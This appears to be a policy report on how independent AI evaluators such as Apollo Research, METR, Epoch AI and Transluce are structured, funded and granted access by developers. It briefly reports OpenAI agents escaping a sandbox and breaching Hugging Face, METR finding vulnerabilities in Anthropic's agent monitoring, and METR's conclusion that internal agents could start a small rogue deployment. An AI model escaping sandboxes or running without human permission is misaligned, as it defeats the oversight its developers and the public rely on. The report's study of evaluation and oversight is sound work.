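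Apollo stayed with Rethink Priorities for about two and a half years. During that time, Open Philanthropy recommended a $2,178,700 grant for Apollo's general support. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held $1,938,314 restricted to Apollo's work.

Apollo Research announced on January 20, 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), and gave three reasons, all related to growth. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It believed safety research and tools had to expand greatly, and that this would be easier as a PBC. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and wanted to help shape that market. Apollo didn't mention any conflict with Rethink Priorities, or any doubt about its independence while it was part of that organization.

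Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This is the right procedure, but Apollo didn't publish the price or the firm's name, so outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair. An evaluator's reputation and relationships with developers may be worth more than its code and are much harder to value.

Apollo raised a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment, to fund the new product work. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not say how much it raised. A separate product team is building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and governance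 work.

Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so it had only one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress.

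The organization had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. The remaining money is supposed to go toward the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting the wider evaluations field or research on scheming.

There is a good case for what Apollo did. Sales could make it less dependent on a few foundations. It can offer staff shares, which should help with hiring. A monitoring tool that developers use might also prevent more harm than another report. And Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might do this, so its larger donors had fair warning.

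Apollo itself best stated the case against in 2023, when it wrote that trying to maximize profits from auditing or safety tools "introduces obvious perverse incentives". Investors eventually want a return. Apollo is offering its product first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include companies whose models it evaluates. It could then lose a customer, as well as its access, over a harsh report. Apollo could also be biased toward alarming findings about scheming, because they would help sell a tool that monitors for it.

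The protections Apollo has announced only partly answer this. The product team is separate from the research team but still has the same shareholders. Mission directors hold one of three board seats and will hold two of six, so the other directors can outvote them on ordinary decisions. In its announcement, Apollo did not say who can remove the mission directors or whether they can block anything, but it did say it was working on further governance mechanisms. Giving the mission directors a veto over any change to an evaluation report would help much more than giving them a minority of board votes.

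An evaluator that mainly publishes findings for outsiders should probably be a charity, because outsiders can inspect its accounts and nobody owns a share of its profits. A public benefit corporation makes more sense for a team that has a product to sell. That team might do better still to put the product in the corporation and the evaluations in a charity, though the two would then need separate boards.

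### Epoch AI's exit

Epoch AI, which began in April 2022, left the same sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and stayed a charity. An early Epoch fundraising post describes Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, which supports sponsored projects, as a core part of Epoch's success. According to Epoch AI (2026), Epoch became an independent 501(c)(3) with its own board when it left in early 2025.

Epoch's new corporation existed before Epoch left Rethink Priorities. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces the corporation's first tax return, for 2024, which lists four unpaid officers, $180,010 in revenue and $84,231 in spending. Most of Epoch's work was still inside Rethink Priorities at that time.

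The money seems to have followed in stages. Impala Digital lists a $3.1 million grant from Rethink Priorities to the new corporation in 2024. Rethink Priorities' accounts show almost exactly that amount in grants promised but not yet paid at the end of the year, so this was very likely Epoch's money that had not yet been transferred. Rethink Priorities still held another $1,364,883 in restricted funds for Epoch.

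In 2025, its first year outside its parent organization, Epoch raised $10.3 million, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff. It needed no valuation or investors, but it needs a large donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

### A worked example

Suppose a team of 15 is leaving a research charity to become its own charity. Its budget for the coming year is $6 million, and the parent has already received all the grants and donations. The figures here are invented, except those from Rethink Priorities or the Los Angeles agreement.

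| Source of the money | Amount | Who must agree | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation A's grant for the team's general work | $2.5 million | Foundation A and the parent | All of it |
| Foundation B's grant for one benchmark | $1.5 million | Foundation B and the parent | All of it |
| Small donations earmarked for the team | $0.5 million | The parent | All of it |
| Government testing contract, which pays as work is done | $0.9 million | The agency and the parent | The contract, but no cash yet |
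| The parent's own general funds | $0.6 million | The parent | Nothing, unless the parent makes a grant |

If everyone agrees, $4.5 million in cash can move to the new charity. The parent holds back 7.5%, or $337,500, for late bills, so the charity opens with $4,162,500. With spending of $500,000 a month, this lasts a little over eight months without the contract income. If Foundation B refuses, the opening cash falls to $2,775,000, which lasts about five and a half months, and the team may have to drop the benchmark. The team should therefore have Foundation B's answer in writing before anyone resigns.

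The 15 staff also have to accept new contracts, and each developer has to sign a new confidentiality agreement. If the staff earn $150,000 on average and have ten days of unused leave each, the parent or the new organization owes them about $87,000 for that leave.

The new charity will have to pay for its own administration. In 2024, Rethink Priorities spent about $843,000 on payroll and benefits administration, human resources services, accounting, lawyers, insurance, information technology and compliance, or 5% of its spending excluding grants to other nonprofits. The same share of a $6 million budget is $300,000, though a small organization would probably pay more. A head of operations might cost another $200,000. If the parent used to charge the team 8%, or $480,000, the team's running costs would rise by only $20,000 a year.

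The move itself would add an estimated $250,000 in costs. This includes $80,000 for lawyers, a little above Rethink Priorities' general legal bill for 2024, and $20,000 for registrations and new systems. The other $150,000 is staff time, assuming two people who each cost $200,000 a year spend half their time on the move for nine months. With the higher running costs and the loss of the parent's $600,000, the team would be $870,000 short in its first year, or about 15% of its budget.

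If the team became a PBC instead, the $4.5 million would stay with the parent. Suppose a valuer priced the team's software at $800,000. The new company would have to raise about $6.15 million, plus the valuer's fee: $800,000 to buy the software, $5.1 million to replace everything except the government contract, and $250,000 for the move. The parent would have $5.3 million for AI evaluation but no evaluation team. It could hire the new company, fund other groups or ask the donors what they want.

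### Signs of a separation in name only

A team can complete all this paperwork and still be under its parent's control. To check, imagine that the evaluator publishes something the parent hates, and ask what the parent could do about it within a month. These are the signs to look for:

- The parent can appoint or remove most of the board. In a US charity, it can do this by being the only voting member. This one is enough on its own to make the evaluator a subsidiary.
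- Most of the directors also work for the parent or sit on its board.
- The parent is the only funder, or it can stop paying at short notice.
- The parent owns the name, the code or the test questions, and can withdraw permission to use them.
- The parent still employs the staff and lends them to the new body.
- Agreements with developers are still in the parent's name.
- The parent sees reports before publication and can ask for changes.

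Sharing one director is much less worrying than sharing a majority of the board. Sentient Futures' executive director stayed on Hive's board after the split, which Balderson describes as a way to keep learning from each other. But if the parent has a stake in an evaluator's results, even a single shared director should stay out of decisions about what to test and publish.

Several of these signs are also normal halfway through a real separation. In 2024, Epoch AI's new corporation had unpaid officers and very little money, while Rethink Priorities held millions of dollars for Epoch's work. Anyone judging a spin-out at that stage should ask for the transfer agreement and the date on which each remaining tie ends.

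## Paying for evaluation without depending on the companies evaluated

An evaluation team that leaves its parent organization needs a new source of funding. The important questions about any funder are whether it gains or loses from the findings and how quickly it could stop paying.

### Foundations

Evaluators that avoid developers' money mostly rely on grants. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of "around $71 million" over six months. METR's first large grant was about $17 million. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes it as METR's share of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities.

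A foundation usually has no product that a bad test result could hurt. The bigger danger in relying on foundations is that few are large. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. An evaluator that falls out with Coefficient would struggle to find another donor of that size.

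Donors can also fail for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to the same article.

Grants can pay for work that nobody else is ready to fund. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood runs on philanthropic money, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends this arrangement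 by arguing that governments move more slowly and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

### Gifts from developers' employees

Staff at AI companies have become rich enough to be major donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* covers the largest expected source of this money. METR refuses such gifts, but Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that also builds tools for studying AI agents, accepts them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it got 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings.

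| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Refuses them | Allows them with disclosure; had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them from employees of frontier companies | Accepts them and publishes the percentages |
| Free model credits | Uses them for evaluations, research and engineering | Allows them and discloses them in the research that used them |
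| Disclosure alongside findings | Conflicts it could not mitigate | Money from the developer, its immediate competitors, or the employees of either |

Transluce also refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. If it does a paid evaluation, it will require the developer to disclose the payment too, even when the developer uses the result only to satisfy its internal rules.

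When employees donate their own money, their company can't simply cancel the gift. But the donors may still own a lot of the company's stock, and they can give elsewhere the next year if they dislike a report. If every Anthropic employee who donated to Transluce had given elsewhere, Transluce would have had to replace almost a third of its 2025 revenue.

Both policies have gaps. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who resigned last month and still holds the developer's shares would not count. METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, which should cover an employee who tells a charitable fund to send money to METR. It's less clear whether the policy covers an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR themselves.

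METR's rule is easier for an outsider to trust, though METR will forgo more money under it as these employees start donating. Transluce's percentages are high enough to be a problem, but Transluce deserves credit for publishing them, because readers can judge for themselves.

### Government money

Governments provide some of METR's money. They don't sell frontier models, and they have a direct use for honest results. But their support can change with politics. A new minister may want different work or none at all, and a government courting AI companies may not welcome an alarming report about one of them. The Aerospace Corporation faced a proposed budget cut within about a year of its founding.

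Contracts also tend to pay for finished work, so they do little to build reserves. An evaluator with contracts from two or three governments would be much safer than one with a single contract of the same total value.

### Fees from developers

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so accepting a developer's fee doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator. But the developer chooses the evaluator and can hire a more lenient one next time.

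Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic now works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The Accenture agreement, announced in September 2026, is by far the largest publicly known. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of work. This figure is each company's planned investment, not the fee Anthropic will pay Accenture.

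Anthropic announced that it will fund the evaluations directly. It said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture is so large that losing these fees would probably do it little harm. Its other business with Anthropic is more worrying. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would hurt their own colleagues' sales.

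IESBA's ethics code for accountants bars an audit firm from having a close business relationship with an audit client unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest is immaterial. The code's examples of such relationships include jointly marketing a package of the two firms' services. Accenture would probably break this rule if it audited Anthropic's accounts.

### The FrontierMath dispute

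Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI shows that a developer's money can damage trust in an evaluator even when nobody has shown that the money changed a result.

Epoch wanted to build a benchmark from hard, unpublished mathematics problems, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

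Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published only after the dispute began, gives the terms on which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

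More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They had agreed to keep their work secret, and most thought that only Epoch would use it, according to a forum post summarized by The Decoder.

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which Epoch had requested but not yet received. The first four versions of the paper therefore didn't mention OpenAI's support. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Epoch had reported less than 2% for earlier models. By then OpenAI had given permission, and Epoch updated the paper and announced the partnership, but it still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

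*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had not told its contributors about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract hadn't prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. If they had known, some might have refused to take part or asked for more money.

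Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI had agreed not to, though only verbally. But outsiders couldn't rule it out, and a company that can read a test in advance can learn what kind of practice its model needs even without training on the answers. The obvious check was to run o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen, but Epoch was still preparing that set a month after OpenAI announced the score.

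Epoch promised to start telling contributors about industry funding and data access before they began work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also promised to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI.

The 50-problem set is useful but limited. OpenAI would still own the problems and have the questions, so it could in principle pay someone to solve them. The set is also so small that only a large amount of cheating would stand out. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on most sets of 50.

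Epoch continued to take OpenAI's money, and OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems. There is some evidence that the funding didn't keep Epoch from publishing unfavorable results. In April 2025, Epoch published a score of about 10% for the public release of o3, which was lower than the figure OpenAI had reported in December and led to bad headlines for the company. The model and the problem set had both changed since then, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false.

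An evaluator offered money by a developer should insist on the right to name the developer from the first day, and turn the money down if the developer refuses. It should also keep ownership of the test, or at least withhold enough of the answers from the developer to run a proper check.

### Free model credits

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens".

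Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges estimates that METR could resell the tokens it receives for many millions of dollars, but doesn't suggest that it would. On this view, an evaluator that refuses a developer's cash but accepts its tokens is not financially independent of that developer.

An evaluator can't test a model without using it, so free access for that purpose is more like lending a car to a crash-test laboratory than paying the laboratory, and it would be odd to count it as income. For example, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, for which Anthropic provided ten business days of access.

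METR would otherwise have to buy the free tokens it uses for everyday research and engineering. A developer can cut off its free tokens quickly, and by then the evaluator's staff may have built their tools around that developer's models. An evaluator could avoid much of this dependence by paying the normal price for everyday use and accepting a developer's free credits only for testing that developer's models. If it can't afford that, it should publish the value of each developer's credits every year.

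### Investors and pooled levies

Investors who dislike a report can't take their money back, which makes them safer than donors in one way. But they own part of the evaluator and expect it to grow, which could push it to sell products to developers, as Apollo Research may do. A venture fund may also own shares in a developer that the evaluator tests.

With a pooled levy, each developer would pay into a common fund according to a fixed formula, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer couldn't reduce its bill by complaining about a report, or reward an evaluator for a favorable one. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included random assignment and payment from a central pool.

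The US already has a levy of this sort in accounting. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect audit firms and funded it mainly through a compulsory fee on public companies. AI evaluation has nothing similar. Developers could start a voluntary funding pool now, but any of them could leave after a bad report, so the pool would need long commitments paid in advance. Developers would also want a say in choosing who runs it.

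### The indirect-dependence argument

An evaluator can refuse all of a developer's money and still rely on donors who own the developer's shares. Gyges makes this argument about METR and Anthropic, and Bak-Coleman makes it about the field. Neither sets it out formally, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Some large donors own shares in AI developers, directly or through foundations.
2. Those donors pay for evaluators.
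3. When the developers do well, the donors have more to give, so the evaluators can expect more money.
4. A harsh report could hurt a developer enough to reduce that money noticeably.
5. Evaluators soften their reports because of this, or a reasonable outsider would suspect that they do.

#### Following the money

The claim that donors own shares in developers is true. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what the stake is worth now. Bass (2026), a hostile critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, claimed on X that the shares held by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion.

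It is less clear whether Coefficient pays for METR. Coefficient once funded the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent. Gyges accepts that METR has since mostly cut that tie, but says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient nor RAND, though it ends with "many others". RAND and METR worked together on Canary, so a payment between them wouldn't be strange. Coefficient's public grants database could help settle the matter, as could RAND's tax return, which must list its grants to other American organizations because RAND is a US charity. Neither would show a private understanding, and the tax return might not list the payment if it was a contract for services.

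Anthropic's shareholders also have a simpler link to METR, one that doesn't depend on RAND. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in 2021, it named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and listed Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the others. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor has been Tallinn. Tallinn and Schmidt may have sold some or all of their shares since. Redwood Research and Epoch AI have an even more direct link, because both get a great deal of money from Coefficient itself.

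#### How strong is the incentive?

Suppose a foundation provides 40% of an evaluator's budget and holds 60% of its wealth in one developer's shares. If the evaluator publishes a report that makes the shares fall 5%, the foundation loses 3% of its wealth. If the foundation then cuts every grant by 3%, the evaluator loses 1.2% of its budget.

That's very little compared with the harm an angry developer could do by cutting off the evaluator's access, and probably less than the evaluator would gain in donations from publishing an important finding. So unless a donor deliberately punishes the evaluator, the weakest part of the argument is the inference that a harsh report would cost the evaluator money because its donors own shares. Neither Gyges nor Bak-Coleman gives an example of a donor doing this.

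The incentive is stronger over many years and for larger questions. If Bass's figures are roughly right, the growth of one company has added billions to what one foundation can give. The Next Web reports Berger's estimate that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. An evaluator that hopes for some of this money has little reason to soften a particular test result, but it might hesitate to conclude that the whole industry should stop. A crash in AI shares could also cut evaluation funding across the field at once, so having five donors is less safe if they all hold the same shares.

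#### Replies

One reply is that the money has mostly come from elsewhere. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from a fortune made at Facebook. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", Berger told the news site Semafor. This answers the concern well for past grants, but less well for future grants if Anthropic's shares become a large part of the foundation's wealth.

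Another reply is that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and can no longer profit personally. Bak-Coleman expected this reply and thinks it misses the point, which is about the structure and not anyone's intentions. He is right that moving the shares doesn't solve the problem, though selling them would, because a charity that holds the shares still has more to give when the price goes up.

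METR's record is also some evidence of its independence. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found "several novel vulnerabilities". But Anthropic had agreed to the exercise and benefits from knowing where its monitoring is weak, so the exercise doesn't show how METR would handle a finding that could stop a launch.

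None of these replies fully addresses the appearance of a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. Most people would probably trust those inspectors less. The comparison is imperfect because some of the AI donors were funding work on AI risk before they owned these shares, but an outsider has no way to know which motive is stronger today.

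The argument is therefore a fairly good complaint about appearance but poor evidence that money has changed a finding. Evaluators could cheaply address the concern by asking large donors whether they hold shares in developers and publishing the answers, and by asking for several years' money in advance so that later changes in share prices matter less. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the review, which seems like a good idea for any evaluator of METR's size.

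### A dependence test

An evaluator can use its own budget to measure much of its dependence on the companies it evaluates. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in reserve. It also gets credits worth $5 million at normal prices, $3 million from Developer X and $2 million from Developer Y.

| Source | Cash | Share of cash | Cash and credits | Share of cash and credits |
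|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation A | $4.0 million | 40% | $4.0 million | 27% |
| Smaller donors | $2.0 million | 20% | $2.0 million | 13% |
| Government contract | $1.5 million | 15% | $1.5 million | 10% |
| Developer X | $1.0 million | 10% | $4.0 million | 27% |
| Developer X's employees | $1.0 million | 10% | $1.0 million | 7% |
| Developer Y | $0.5 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 17% |
| Total | $10.0 million | 100% | $15.0 million | 100%, before rounding |

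This evaluator depends mostly on Foundation A if only cash is counted. If the foundation stopped funding it and spending stayed the same, the evaluator would be short $4 million a year and its reserve would last 15 months.

Developer X is a bigger risk than the foundation, even though it provides only 10% of the evaluator's cash, because X and its employees together provide a third of everything the evaluator receives. If X stopped paying, the free credits would end too, and its employees would quite possibly stop giving. The evaluator would then lose $2 million in cash and need another $3 million to replace the credits, and its reserve would last only 12 months.

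The result depends on how the credits are priced, since the evaluator would surely use fewer if it had to pay for them. At a quarter of the normal price, X and its employees would still account for 24% of the total. If the evaluator instead excludes the credits it uses to test X's own models, and these are a third of what X gives, the share is 29%.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code offers a useful comparison because it limits how much auditors can depend on one client's fees. When one client of public importance, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives an opinion. After five such years, it must normally resign. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the remedy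 is an outside review.

The invented evaluator stays under the 15% limit if it counts only fees, because X's fees make up 10% of the evaluator's cash income. Adding gifts from X's employees brings X's share to 20%. Adding credits raises it far above the limit and puts Developer Y over 15% too. An AI evaluator should use the wider count, because a developer's credits are worth money and its employees often own its shares.

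Existing evaluators would get mixed results on this test. Transluce received no fees from developers in 2025, but Anthropic's employees provided more than twice the 15% limit. METR would score zero on fees and employees' gifts, so its result would depend on the value of its credits. Accenture would very likely pass easily despite its joint business with Anthropic, so the test can't replace a check on other commercial ties. Epoch AI doesn't test its main donor, Coefficient, so the accountants' limit doesn't apply to that funding, but the survival calculation does.

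A new spin-out will often exceed the 15% limit at first, because it starts with one or two large donors and any credits it can get. It could reasonably take five years, the same period auditors are allowed, to bring each developer's share of its income below 15%, as long as it publishes the figures each year. Until then, an outsider should review any report on a developer that is over the limit. The spin-out should also keep enough in reserve to operate for a year without its largest source of funding, since it may need that long to find another.

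## Agreeing terms of access and publication with developers

A safety team inside an AI developer can usually query an unreleased model, read the training records and talk to the engineer who wrote them. An outside team has to negotiate for each of these, and the developer can refuse any of them.

Control over access gives developers more power over evaluators than money does. An evaluator can look for another donor, but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model. The developer has less to lose if the relationship ends, since it can invite a friendlier evaluator. It doesn't need to make threats, because an evaluator that hopes to return next year already knows it could lose access.

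The summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the staff needed good relations with the companies, and so had a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction. They also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but readers can't check whether METR would have left out the same claims about a company it didn't need good relations with.

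The AI Evaluator Forum tried to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations in AEF-1, a standard it published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favorable report because he fears that the developer won't invite him back after a harsh one. Bak-Coleman is right that rules for one evaluation can't fully remove an evaluator's worry about being invited to the next. A contract can reduce that worry, though, if it fixes several rounds of access in advance and limits the developer's grounds for ending them.

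### The contract terms

#### Systems and records

Evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses a lot, because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model.

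The contract should therefore list the internal models the evaluator can use, the documents it can read and the staff it can interview. It should also specify whether the evaluator can see the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

An evaluator should ask for the complete set of records or the right to draw its own random sample. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile account of METR's methods, reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's rogue agents in 2026, they couldn't open OpenAI's systems directly and had to request datasets. On the first two visits they had 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and they got the full set on the third. OpenAI's selection may have been sensible, but investigators can't tell from a sample what is missing from it.

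#### Duration

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of those days. That is enough time to run tests prepared in advance, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If an evaluator gets only a fixed period, the period should start on the day its access works, because a slow IT department can easily use up a week.

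#### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator that works with several developers also holds secrets about each that the others would want to know.

METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

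The agreement should define what is confidential and for how long. It should also include an exception for emergencies. GovAI calls for clear escalation mechanisms, which could mean that an evaluator who finds an urgent danger reports it first to the developer's board and then to a named government agency. Without this exception, the evaluator might have to choose between breaking its contract and keeping quiet.

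#### Redaction rights

A redaction right lets the developer remove confidential material from the evaluator's report. A narrow right covers specific things, such as trade secrets and security details, and requires the developer to explain each cut, while a broad one covers anything that isn't already public.

The cuts can be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been cut from its GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts had affected the conclusions.

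An outside evaluator can also check a developer's redactions of its own documents. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the passages it withheld from the public. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, one of which was their scope.

#### The right to disclose a redaction

If an evaluator can't say that a developer removed material from its report, readers can't tell a thin report from a heavily redacted one. METR now negotiates for the right to disclose whether a developer redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material.

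This leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as significant. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without notice. It would be better to mark all redactions, even ones the evaluator considers trivial, and give the general subject of each.

#### Veto over publication

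A veto lets the developer stop a whole report. METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain reports for their approval. An evaluator should refuse such terms and set a deadline for comments, so that a developer can't block a report by never replying. Thirty days seems reasonable for most reports.

A developer's comments on a draft can catch mistakes, but they can also soften the wording. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI gave feedback on "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in the rogue-agent investigation, and the authors incorporated it. A developer is well placed to correct facts about its own systems, but it is a poor judge of how alarming those facts should sound. The evaluator could accept only factual corrections, or publish the developer's other comments alongside the report.

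#### Security duties

A small organization that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a large amount of credits, worth about $600,000 by Ottenheimer's account. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

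The contract should set a security standard the evaluator can afford, a deadline for reporting a breach, and rules for deleting files at the end. These terms can be hard to meet for a spin-out that has just lost its parent's IT department. Working on the developer's premises makes this easier because the sensitive files stay there. But the developer may then be able to see every search the evaluators run, so the evaluators need somewhere else to keep private notes and drafts.

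#### Termination

If a developer can end an engagement at any time and for any reason, the other terms are worth much less. The evaluator should ask for a notice period, a written reason, and the right to disclose the termination and publish any findings up to that date.

METR gave up this last protection in the Frontier Risk Report. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public ever learning that it had taken part. None of the four named participants used this option, but it would have let a company withdraw as soon as it saw what the findings were likely to be.

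### How access grew

METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested several early versions of GPT-4. It couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which had improvements directly relevant to the abilities under test, such as a longer memory for text. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would need experiments with fine-tuning and with the final model. METR later described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as research collaborations or "informal pilots of what an audit might involve".

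By October 2025, METR was reviewing a developer's argument about risk as well as its model. For its review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

For the Frontier Risk Report of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed that company's approval to use its non-public information in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

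METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably helped get four rivals into one report, but a government deciding which company to worry about would have wanted those comparisons.

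METR staff also began working on developers' premises. After the three-week exercise at Anthropic, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October 2026.

#### The push for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo welcomed this but warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

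The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter on September 18. It called on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators who can examine the companies' practices and serious incidents as well as their models. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes these conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest.
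- Frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant commercial business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them share how their conclusions differ.
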